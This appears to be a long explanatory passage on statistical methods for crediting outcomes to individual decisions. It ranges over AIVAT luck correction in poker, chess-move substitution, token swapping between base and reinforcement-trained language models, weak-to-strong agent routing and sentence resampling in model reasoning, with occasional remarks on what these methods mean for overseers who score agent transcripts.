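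For example, suppose a program draws a good or a bad card with equal probability, then bets or checks (declines to bet), again with equal probability. The results, in chips, are:

| Card and choice | Result | Corrected, accurate judge | Corrected, poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good card, bet | +10 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Good card, check | +4 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Bad card, bet | −6 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Bad card, check | −2 | 1.5 | 1 |
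| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The accurate judge values the game at 1.5 before the draw, at 7 after a good card and at 10 after a bet with that card. In the first row, the card correction is 1.5 − 7 = −5.5 and the choice correction is 7 − 10 = −3, which together reduce the result from +10 to 1.5. The poor judge values a good card at 3 and a bad one at −3. It then values a good card at 2 after a bet and 6 after a check, wrongly ranking the check higher, and a bad card at −2 after either. Its corrections in the first row are −3 and +2. With the poor judge's corrections, the average result is still exactly 1.5, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary, still falls from about 6.1 chips to 4.6.

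Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to score language models that each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per hundred hands. Averaging over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for actions by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor GPT-5.4 leaves a loss of 17.84. The same corrections change Claude Opus 4.6's result from a win of 20.94 to a loss of 20.35.

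### How much data the correction saves

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands in which a program played itself at no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The standard deviation of a single hand's result was 25.96 chips. Correcting for the cards reduced it to 21.29. Including the hands the program could have held brought it to 16.07, and correcting for the program's own choices as well brought it to 8.10, about a third of the original. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands.

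The judge in this test was poor because its estimates came from a drastically simplified version of the game that did not distinguish between most card situations. In a second test, the opponent was a much stronger program, but the estimates came from the same weak judge. The standard deviation still fell almost as far, from 26.31 to 8.30. In principle, an overseer weaker than the agent could correct a total for luck in the same way.

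The published version of *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. In late 2016 DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 49.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a 95% margin of error of 22.0. AIVAT estimated the win rate at 48.6, with a margin of 4.0. Using DeepStack's own value estimates, it reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which is equivalent to having 44 times as much data. Against one player, Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack's raw result was a loss of 8.7 with a margin of 75.3, but AIVAT's estimate was a win of 41.1 with a margin of 13.8. DeepStack also won 14 of 28 matches that were played until one side had no chips left. With an extremely simple value estimate, which took a player's chance of winning to be their share of the chips, AIVAT still put DeepStack's true chance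 of winning a match at 59%, give or take 1.8 points.

Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 7.0 big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 8.8. AIVAT changed the estimate to a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Correcting the same hands for the cards alone, with a different judge, reduced the standard error only to 8.5.

### Estimates fitted to the data

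These last figures appear in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026), which shows what can go wrong when the analyst doesn't fix the estimates in advance. Kim and Sandholm first tuned the estimates to make the corrected Pluribus results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, with small standard errors. Poker players consider even 10 immense, and the players can't all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Next, Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates toward a chosen conclusion. From the same hands, they could then show with overwhelming statistical significance either that every player had won or that every player had lost.

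The proof no longer applies in these cases because the estimates depend on which outcomes occurred. Kim and Sandholm mainly recommend fixing the value function before looking at the evaluation data. An overseer who keeps adjusting a scoring model on the transcripts it is supposed to score runs the same risk.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the judge's estimates are less certain. On the Pluribus data, this lowered the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the raw results had a standard error of 8.8, which the judge, trained on little data, had raised to 9.9 before the reweighting. The weights can also introduce bias if the judge's estimates tend to be less certain for hands that one side wins, although Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias here at only 0.3.

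### Dividing the edge among betting rounds

An unbiased estimate of the total edge does not justify dividing that edge among the four betting rounds. Suppose an analyst splits each hand in two and removes luck from both halves. The first half is credited with the change from the starting value to the judge's estimate at the midpoint, and the second with the change from that estimate to the final result. If the judge's midpoint estimates are too high by an average of 3 big blinds, the first half gets 3 too much credit and the second gets 3 too little, but the total doesn't change. AIVAT's corrections can't be used to locate the skill either, because they average zero in every round. In the card example, betting with a good card counts as 3 chips of good luck under the accurate judge and 2 chips of bad luck under the poor one, yet both produce the same average.

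The split between rounds can therefore be wrong even when the total is right. The split is trustworthy only if the estimates are right on average at every boundary between rounds, for the positions these players actually reach and under a stated continuation policy.

Billings and Kan's method, DIVAT, does produce a split. For each round it works out how two straightforward players, who bet according to the strength of their hands and never bluff, would have bet. It then credits a player with the difference in value between the actual betting and this baseline. Billings and Kan valued Alfred's hand in two ways, first as if all betting stopped after the current round, then by playing out the possible later cards with standard betting. Alfred's credit, in big blinds, was:

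| Round | No later betting | Standard later betting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 0.207 | 0.029 |
| Flop | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Turn | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| River | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.462 | 1.189 |

The total falls by about a fifth, but the credit before the flop falls by six sevenths. The second measure accounts for the extra bets Betty could win later if the flop helped her hand.

They also split the edge over three long matches, here in big blinds per hundred hands:

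| Match | Before the flop | Flop | Turn | River | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 against PsOpti6 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Gautam Rao against PsOpti1 | −8.0 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Vexbot against PsOpti4 | −1.1 | −3.2 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.1 |

In the first match, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 use the same component to play before the flop, so neither should have an edge there, and DIVAT shows practically none. Vexbot, a program that adapts to its opponent, seems to have made all its profit on the river. Rao, a world-class professional, lost heavily before the flop but won back nearly all of that loss on the flop.

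But Rao's early losses may have helped produce the later gains. Billings and Kan warn that a player may deliberately misplay an early round to draw bigger mistakes from the opponent later, and they consider the sum across rounds more meaningful than the individual rounds. They also found that changing the baseline's settings hardly moved the total for Rao's match, which stayed between 1.05 and 1.34, but they didn't show whether the split across rounds was equally stable.

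A loss can also show up later than the mistake that caused it. Provost and colleagues found that in about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two private cards were of the same suit. It mostly made this mistake before the flop and carried it through the rest of the hand, so splitting losses by betting round could attribute the loss to the wrong round. Their benchmark separates lucky cards from lucky actions but has no measure for each betting round. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that expert advice chosen to fit each situation cut GPT-5.5's corrected loss from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands. That total doesn't show whether the advice helped most before the flop or on the river.

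### Flaky tools and lucky searches

An agent's run also has chance events, such as lucky searches, tool timeouts and the model's random sampling. The same correction would work if the analyst knew their probabilities. These are easy to find for a river card, because every unseen card is equally likely, but nobody has a list of everything a search engine might have returned and how likely each result was.

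Wrong probabilities do more damage than wrong value estimates. If the analyst assumes probabilities $q(a)$ when the true ones are $p(a)$, the correction averages

$$\sum_a \big(q(a)-p(a)\big)\,u(a)$$

instead of zero. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.6 after a tool call works and 0.2 after it fails. The tool fails 10% of the time, but the analyst believes it fails 5% of the time. Each call then adds an average of 0.02 to the agent's corrected score, and ten such calls add 0.2. Collecting more runs won't remove this error.

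Evaluators can avoid the problem for some events by controlling the randomness themselves. If they build a test environment in which tools fail at random at a rate they set, they know the exact probability of failure.

Duplicate matches, in which players replay the same cards with the seats swapped, need no probabilities. But Billings and Kan point out that once the players act differently, the play that follows is no longer directly comparable. Two agents that receive the same recorded tool responses would have this problem as soon as they issued different commands.

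The agent's sampling is the closest match to a known poker strategy, because a developer can see the probability its model gave to each token. But the correction needs a value for every alternative, and an agent can write the same command in many ways, so in practice the analyst would have to sample some alternatives and estimate the value of each.

Subtracting this luck makes sense when comparing two agents on average, but not when asking what decided a single run. If an agent that usually picks a hopeless approach happens to pick a good one at step 40 and succeeds because of it, AIVAT would count the gain from that step as luck and subtract it.

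## Giving a weaker player a few of the stronger player's choices

The luck corrections from poker give a more precise estimate of a player's total edge, but they can't show which decisions produced it. A substitution experiment tests this more directly. The weaker player makes most of the choices, the stronger player makes a few, and the experimenter measures how much the results improve. If those few choices close most of the gap between the two players, the edge was concentrated in them.

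A natural summary is the share of the gap closed:

$$R = \frac{\text{score with borrowed choices} - \text{weaker player's score}}{\text{stronger player's score} - \text{weaker player's score}}$$

In substitution, the weaker player resumes after each borrowed choice instead of handing over the rest of the run. The scores come from finished games or marked answers, so they don't depend on estimates of value. A judge often decides where to borrow, and a poor judge will pick places where help makes little difference. But as long as the judge decides before seeing the result, it can't inflate the measured improvement.

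### A few moves in a chess game

Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, ran this experiment with Stockfish playing both sides at a rating of 1500, the level of a solid club player. A helper, Stockfish at its maximum rating of 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without help, White averaged 0.51, with the slight edge coming from moving first. White would almost always win if the helper chose every move, so the helper could add at most about 0.49 to White's average score.

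| Moves replaced | Score, random moves | Share of gap | Score, chosen moves | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0% | 0.656 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.533 | 5% | 0.762 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.553 | 9% | 0.838 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.570 | 12% | 0.907 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.585 | 15% | | |

Giving the club player the stronger player's choice on one well-chosen move helped more than doing so on five random moves. On most moves, the club player's own choice is evidently good enough that replacing it changes little.

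The helper uses a threshold rule to decide when to replace one of White's moves. After each of Black's moves, it generates ten moves at the 1500 level, as a sample of what White might play, and averages the values of the resulting positions. It then does the same with ten moves of its own. If its own average is higher by at least the threshold, it plays the best of its moves for White. The best threshold for a single replacement was 0.205, or about 20 percentage points of expected score. With three replacements, the best thresholds were 0.133 for the first, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third. A helper with several replacements left can use one on a modest gap, while a helper with only one left should wait for a larger gap, but not so long that the game ends first. Keren found these thresholds by playing many games with different values, which took more than a month on a 32-core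 server for three replacements.

Keren converted Stockfish's evaluations to expected results using curves fitted to finished games, as Lichess does, but fitted a separate curve for each move number. The helper did substantially better with these adjusted values than with the engine's own estimates.

These results show strong concentration, but only in games between equals. Black is also a 1500 player, so a lead of about 20 points often lasts to the end. Against a 3190 opponent, White's other moves would include several mistakes that could each lose the game, and playing three of the stronger player's moves would surely achieve little. The figures would probably also be lower for people. Keren found that, from positions where White's expected score was equally good, people went on to score about 0.08 less than engines because they more often failed to win from winning positions.

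The helper also examines every position in the game to replace three moves. It is far stronger than the player it helps and has a good model of what that player is about to do, but a weaker overseer would have neither advantage.

### Choosing the best replay afterwards

Keren also tried choosing the move with hindsight. After each game, a program replayed it once for every move, with the helper replacing only that move, and kept the best result. This scored a perfect 1.0, but that may not mean that every game White failed to win contained one move that would have won it.

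But replacing one random move barely improves on no help at all, so the perfect score must come from somewhere else. As Keren notes, it takes only one win among all the replays. Stockfish at reduced strength chooses its moves partly at random, so each replay becomes a new game after the replaced move. If White wins each replay with probability $p$, and the replays are independent, the chance of at least one win in $N$ replays is

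$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.4$, ten replays include at least one win 99.4% of the time, and forty almost always do. Real replays aren't fully independent, since two that change late moves share most of the game, but there are enough of them that the method would score close to 1.0 even if the helper never changed a move. The score therefore measures the effect of picking a winning replay after seeing the results, and is almost no evidence of the helper's skill or of which move mattered.

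A milder version gave a much smaller improvement. The helper now stepped in when the present gap looked better than what it could expect by waiting. Keren continued each game along two branches, one where the helper stepped in at once and one where it waited for its next opportunity, and kept the better result. The average score rose by only 0.018, which Keren takes as a sign that the rule seldom misses a good moment. This gain is puzzlingly small. If White wins 60% of games, it wins at least one of two independent games 84% of the time, so keeping the better result should have added more through luck alone. Perhaps the helper seldom got a second opportunity.

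Anyone who investigates a failed agent run can make the same mistake. Suppose an analyst reruns it from each of 50 steps, changing one thing each time, and one rerun succeeds. That step may have been decisive, or the agent may succeed about once in 50 attempts even without a change. To find out, the analyst can repeat the successful change many more times and compare its success rate with that of control forks, which are reruns from the same step with nothing changed. The original success shouldn't count toward the new estimate, because it is the reason the analyst picked the step.

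### Swapping tokens between two versions of a model

Most substitution experiments with language models use the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the choices that led to correct answers become more likely. The version from before this training, called the base model, is the weaker player. Both versions share a vocabulary, so an experimenter can have one write an answer and replace individual tokens with the other's choices.

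*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, does this in both directions and calls it cross-sampling. At every position, both models read the same text and assign a probability to each possible next token. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the difference between the models is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}$$

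This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the models give every token the same probability and about 0.69 when they share no possible token. For example, if one model gives "So" a probability of 0.7 and "Wait" 0.3, while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.13. Whenever the divergence exceeds a set threshold, the other model supplies the next token, and then the first model continues.

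In the forward direction, the base model writes the solution but takes some tokens from the trained model. The reverse direction exchanges their roles. The team used Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. The problems came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. The token counts below exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

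| Contest | Training | Direction | Tokens swapped per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
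| 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

In each forward test, the borrowed tokens were enough to bring the base model roughly to the trained model's level. With SimpleRL on the 2025 contest, the base model did slightly better than the trained model. The reverse tests show that the trained model's gain depends on its own choices at these positions, since replacing them removed the whole gain.

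The team also limited the number of swaps and let the first model finish alone once they ran out. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, and accuracy then changed smoothly as the limit rose. This suggests that the gain comes from many small contributions, whereas in Keren's games a single move closed 30% of the gap.

On answers to the 2024 problems, the divergence between the models was close to zero at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL and more than 83% with DAPO. On average, it was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers varied a lot around this pattern, with large divergences scattered throughout.

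A reader also can't find these positions by looking for particular words. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the models hardly differed at the great majority of places where it appeared. The base model's substitutes were also mostly plausible in context, so a person reading the transcript of a reverse test would have little reason to stop at the tokens that ruined the answer.

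Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, tested a pair of models that differed in size as well as training. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a reasoning model with 8 billion supplied about 8% of the tokens. With this help, the small model recovered most of the large one's ability and outperformed a reasoning model of its own size. The largest disagreements between the two models came early, most often about 5% of the way through an answer. Words associated with planning made up 14% of the tokens at these points, compared with 1.9% of all tokens.

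Shen and colleagues also report that disagreement coincides with the small model's own uncertainty, which would help a weak overseer. But this overlap is partly built into their measure of disagreement, cross-entropy, which equals the small model's uncertainty plus a term for how far apart the two models are. A position where the small model is very uncertain will therefore score highly even if the large model is just as uncertain.

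### When an exact match proves little

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest-looking but least informative result. It tested four pairs of base and trained models on 500 mathematics problems. The base model wrote each answer but used the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from its own. Only 1–4% of tokens changed, yet accuracy matched the trained model's exactly in all four pairs.

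With these corrections, the base model was almost bound to match the trained model's accuracy. Both models always chose their most probable token (greedy decoding). The experimenter inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' choices differed, and everywhere else the base model wrote that same token anyway, so the corrected text is in effect the trained model's own answer. The experiment establishes that the two models prefer different tokens at only 1–4% of positions in that answer, but not that a base model reasons well with occasional help.

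In another, more useful test, the base model used the trained model's token wherever its own uncertainty was above a fixed level, without checking whether the trained model disagreed. This applied to 1.2–8.3% of tokens. With this help, the base model matched the trained model in one pair, came close in another and improved substantially on its unaided performance in the remaining two. The weaker model's uncertainty was thus a fair guide to where help would be useful, although the help still had to come from the stronger model.

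### One opening word and the choices after it

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoid an exact copy by keeping some randomness. Their procedure, RL-REPLACE, compares the two models' preferred tokens at each position. If they match, the base model samples the next token from its own probabilities, so it may still produce a different one. If they differ, the procedure inserts the trained model's preferred token. Both models then process the extended text, and the comparison repeats.

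The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base and a trained version of it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem. The base model answered correctly 10.00% of the time and the trained model 19.32%. RL-REPLACE took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and reached 18.44%, closing 90.5% of the gap (95% interval: 77% to 109%). In three model pairs on an easier set of problems, it closed between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gap.

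A high figure isn't very surprising here either, because the trained model still overrules the base model at every disagreement. The controls are more interesting, since they separate the gain into parts. Every RL-REPLACE answer began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually do, so in one control Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with that word and write the rest unaided. In another, the base model began with "Alright" and then used its own preferred token at each later disagreement instead of drawing one at random.

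| Condition | Correct | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| "Alright", then base model alone | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then base model's preferred token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The second control matters because, at a disagreement, RL-REPLACE both stops the base model from drawing a token at random and substitutes the trained model's choice. Stopping the random draw added 1.5 percentage points and using the trained model's choice added another 3.7, so most of the later benefit came from what the trained model chose.

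The 35% for one word is a rough figure. Lengthening the opening to "Alright, I" lowered accuracy to 11.61%, and separate runs of the unaided base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%. The table also doesn't divide the gain into independent shares, since the later choices may help partly because of the opening, and recovered shares need not add up.

Other work also suggests that an opening can matter a great deal. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 76.9% when its answer started with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay". With ten random openings, accuracy ranged from 27.0% to 47.1%. Extending the good opening to "Okay, so I need to find the" left accuracy about the same, but accuracy fell once the opening began to mention the particular problem. "Okay" seems to work as a cue for a kind of text the model saw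 in training. Few people looking for the decisive step in a solution would pick this word, because it contains no mathematics.

Later in the answer, a token from the trained model helps only in the right place. One 2025 AIME problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives two families of solutions, with 67 pairs in one and 51 in the other. In one RL-REPLACE answer, the text reached the total of 118, and the base model's preferred next token would have started a new section, but the trained model supplied "Wait" instead. The base model, which wrote most of the text that followed, then checked for overlap, found that (0, 0) was in both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model alone got this problem wrong in all 16 attempts, while RL-REPLACE got it right in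 10.

In an answer to another problem, "Wait" came just after a rhombus's diagonals had been placed along the coordinate axes. The base model then rightly questioned that assumption but kept it and got the wrong answer. The same borrowed word helped a lot in the first case but didn't help here because of what the base model did next.

Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting "Wait" by rule, without using the trained model. One rule put it in place of a section heading that came after a formula, which cut accuracy to 4.48%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Yet the trained model uses the word almost six times per answer on average.

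On eight problems, both the base and the trained model failed all 16 attempts, but RL-REPLACE succeeded at least once. Its accuracy on those eight was 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 answers to each problem. The first figure was bound to be too high because they had picked the problems on which RL-REPLACE succeeded, and they don't count these problems as evidence that RL-REPLACE goes beyond the trained model.

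The trained model's edge depends on how many attempts each model gets. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems at least once and the trained model 61.4%, so the edge was gone. RL-REPLACE solved 67.5%, more than either model, so its borrowed tokens did more than make the base model imitate the trained one.

### How few is 250 tokens?

Borrowing 4% of tokens, which researchers in this area often call "sparse", can still put borrowed tokens in most of an answer's sentences. The average RL-REPLACE answer is 6,217 tokens long, so 4% of it is about 250 tokens. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, that is one borrowed token per sentence on average. If the borrowed tokens were scattered at random, about 63% of the sentences would contain at least one, and an overseer who wanted to review all of those sentences would have to read most of the answer.

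The 4% also understates the trained model's influence, because each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues from. The base model's own answers average 3,248 tokens and the trained model's average 6,504, but when the base model borrows 4% of its tokens, its answers are almost as long as the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues write that sparse "describes how many tokens are borrowed, not how far their effect reaches".

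Replacements are most frequent at the start of an answer but continue throughout. The trained model supplies about 6% of tokens in the first tenth of an answer and a little over 3% in most of the second half, and half of all replacements come after the first 40% of the answer. This is compatible with what Shen and colleagues found, since they looked only at the largest 1% of disagreements. The two models differ most sharply at the start and in smaller ways after that.

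Most of the replacements also look trivial. Zhang and colleagues sorted the replacements in 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and another 12% moved text into or out of mathematical notation. "Alright", "Wait" and similar words made up less than 3%. Some of the trivial-looking changes may have no effect, but the experiment inserts them all together, so it can't show which.

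In percentage terms, chess looks no more concentrated. Three of White's 40 moves would be 7.5%, a larger share than the 250 tokens borrowed in an answer. But a person can study three moves, so a method that narrows a game to three candidates leaves an analyst much less to do than one that narrows an answer to 250 tokens.

A weaker model can at least help find the places. Zhang and colleagues took the 10% of positions where the two models' probabilities differed most. Given one of these positions and one from the rest, the base model's uncertainty alone was enough to tell which was which about 95% of the time. But sampling from the base model with a more elaborate method at those positions left its accuracy at 9.84%, no better than before.

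### Which agent actions need the stronger model

An agent's actions are larger and fewer than tokens, so they are closer to chess moves. Companies have a practical reason to find out which actions need a strong model, because they could then run a cheap model for the rest. An obvious signal is disagreement between the models, so perhaps the strong model should take the steps where it would have done something different.

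Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, point out that disagreement means little when the strong model also disagrees with itself. They subtract the second kind from the first:

$$S = \Pr(Y_s \neq y_w) - \Pr(Y_s \neq Y_s')$$

Here $y_w$ is the weak model's proposed action, and $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$ are two independent proposals from the strong model. Suppose the strong model is equally likely to choose any of ten actions, and the weak model proposes one of them. The strong model's proposal differs from the weak model's 90% of the time, but two of the strong model's own proposals also differ 90% of the time, so the score is 0. If the strong model always chose a different action from the weak model's, the score would be 1.

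The score approximates the chance that the strong model's action is right minus the chance that the weak model's is. Most agent actions have no known right answer, so Noorani and colleagues treat the strong model's own probabilities as the probabilities of being right, which makes the approximation only as good as the strong model. They train small predictors to estimate both terms from the weak model's internal activity, so the strong model doesn't have to run at every step after training.

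They tested the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a suitable product. The weak model was Qwen3-8B, and the strong one was an agent trained for this task. Each method could pass a given share of actions to the strong model. The table shows the share of 200 tasks completed.

| How actions were chosen | 20% of actions | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected disagreement | 21.0% | 46.0% | 76.5% |
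| Raw disagreement | 6.5% | 26.0% | 71.5% |
| At random | 16.0% | 20.0% | 50.5% |
| Weak model's uncertainty about each token | 4.0% | 15.0% | 40.5% |

When 20% of the weak model's actions could be replaced with the strong model's, choosing them by raw disagreement did much worse than choosing at random. Corrected disagreement did better than random by 5 points, which is within the noise for 200 tasks, but its advantage was clear at 40% and 60%. Choosing by the weak model's own uncertainty did worse than random at every percentage tested, so the encouraging results from mathematics may not carry over. Uncertainty about individual words may not identify the actions that would make the model fail the task.

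The correction made no measurable difference in a second test, on tasks that involve calling software functions. Noorani and colleagues attribute this to the strong model, GPT-5-mini, also doing poorly on those tasks.

*TwinRouterBench* (2026) makes the reverse substitution. It gives a step of a multi-step run to a cheaper model and accepts the change if the whole run still succeeds in the same number of steps. This test uses real outcomes, but one run per change makes it noisy. If an agent fails a fifth of the time whatever happens at that step, a fifth of the harmless changes will look harmful.

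Random choice is hard to beat in this setting. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a small model could pass 30% of its actions to a stronger one. It completed 48% of its tasks alone, 60% when the actions to pass on were chosen at random, and 69% when a trained gate chose them. Random choice therefore gave more than half of the improvement, and the paper reports that the gate and random choice were not clearly separated. In Keren's chess games, using the stronger player's choices on five random moves closed only 15% of the gap. The stronger model's edge may be spread more evenly over its steps than the chess engine's, or the gate may not yet be good at finding the steps that matter.

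## Resampling one sentence of a model's reasoning

Substitution needs a second, stronger model to supply the replacements. An analyst with only one model can still test its steps by resampling. The analyst deletes a sentence from the model's reasoning, has the same model continue from that point many times, and checks whether the answers change. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Anchors* to measure how much each sentence matters.

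### Cutting and continuing

To test a sentence $S$, Bogdan and colleagues keep everything before it and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times, each time beginning with a replacement sentence, $T$. They also collect 100 continuations that keep $S$. If the two sets lead to different answers, $S$ affected the answer.

Often, though, the model simply writes nearly the same sentence again, and that continuation shows nothing about what would have happened without it. The researchers therefore keep only the continuations in which $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. A small language model converts each sentence to a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in their data. The counterfactual importance of $S$ is then

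$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big] = \sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of continuations with $S$ that end in answer $a$, and $p'(a)$ is the share among those that replaced $S$ with something different. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

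Suppose the model answers 19 in 90 of the 100 continuations that keep $S$, and 20 in the other 10. When it has to replace $S$, 60 of the 100 replacements mean the same thing as $S$ and 40 don't. Of those 40, 12 lead to 19 and 28 lead to 20. The importance of $S$, based on those 40, is $0.3\log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7\log(0.7/0.1)$, or about 1.03. If the calculation had included all 100 replacements, and the 60 near-copies led to 19 as often as $S$ did, the importance would have been only 0.21.

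The measure has no sign, so a very good idea and a very bad one can score equally. To tell them apart, the analyst can plot, for each sentence, the share of continuations from that point that reach the correct answer. This plot is a win-probability curve with the model itself as the continuation policy.

### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten hard mathematics problems. They chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence can change the outcome on a problem the model always or never solves. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences each, and had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function.

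Calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences, but they mattered less than sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems. Calculations probably mattered less because they usually follow from a plan, so if an analyst deletes one, the model does it again.

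Bogdan and colleagues warn that the importance estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. With ten continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 16 percentage points. Noise also tends to inflate the importance score, because the score is a divergence and can't go below zero. Plans still scored higher than calculations, even though calculations had fewer differing replacements and noise should therefore have inflated their scores more.

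The larger worry is that the result comes from only 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems. Other kinds of reasoning may depend less on planning and more on, say, recalling the right fact. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes* applies the same method to legal reasoning, but an overseer shouldn't assume that the decisive sentences in every field will be plans.

### Forcing an answer early

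Some earlier work measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this. They added the opening words of a final answer after each sentence and recorded what the model wrote next. By this measure, the sentences with calculations were the most important.

One of their problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the two methods disagree. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. It found the decimal value, 419,430, by sentence 33 and the answer of 19 by sentence 41.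 It then noted the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and explained the mistake in sentence 66.

Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 misses that sentence's importance. The model has decided to do the conversion but hasn't done it, so it has little to base an answer on except its earlier answer of 20. The forced answers can improve only once the calculation has made progress, so the method attributes the improvement to the calculation rather than to the decision made up to 28 sentences earlier.

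Forcing an answer replaces the model's usual continuation policy with one that stops and answers immediately. A chess engine that searches too few plies makes a similar error. Forced answers measure what the model could answer if it had to stop there, but they are a poor guide to which choice led to the eventual result.

### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence once may not remove its idea. If we delete a plan at sentence 30 but the model returns to it at sentence 41, the final answer may not change, and the plan will look unimportant even though the model depended on it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by deleting the idea again each time it returns.

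After resampling from the deleted sentence, their procedure searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, it resamples from there and searches again. The number of rounds the idea survives is its *resilience*. The researchers then measure importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

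The only change from the earlier formula is that every later sentence $T_j$, not just the immediate replacement, must differ in meaning from $S_i$.

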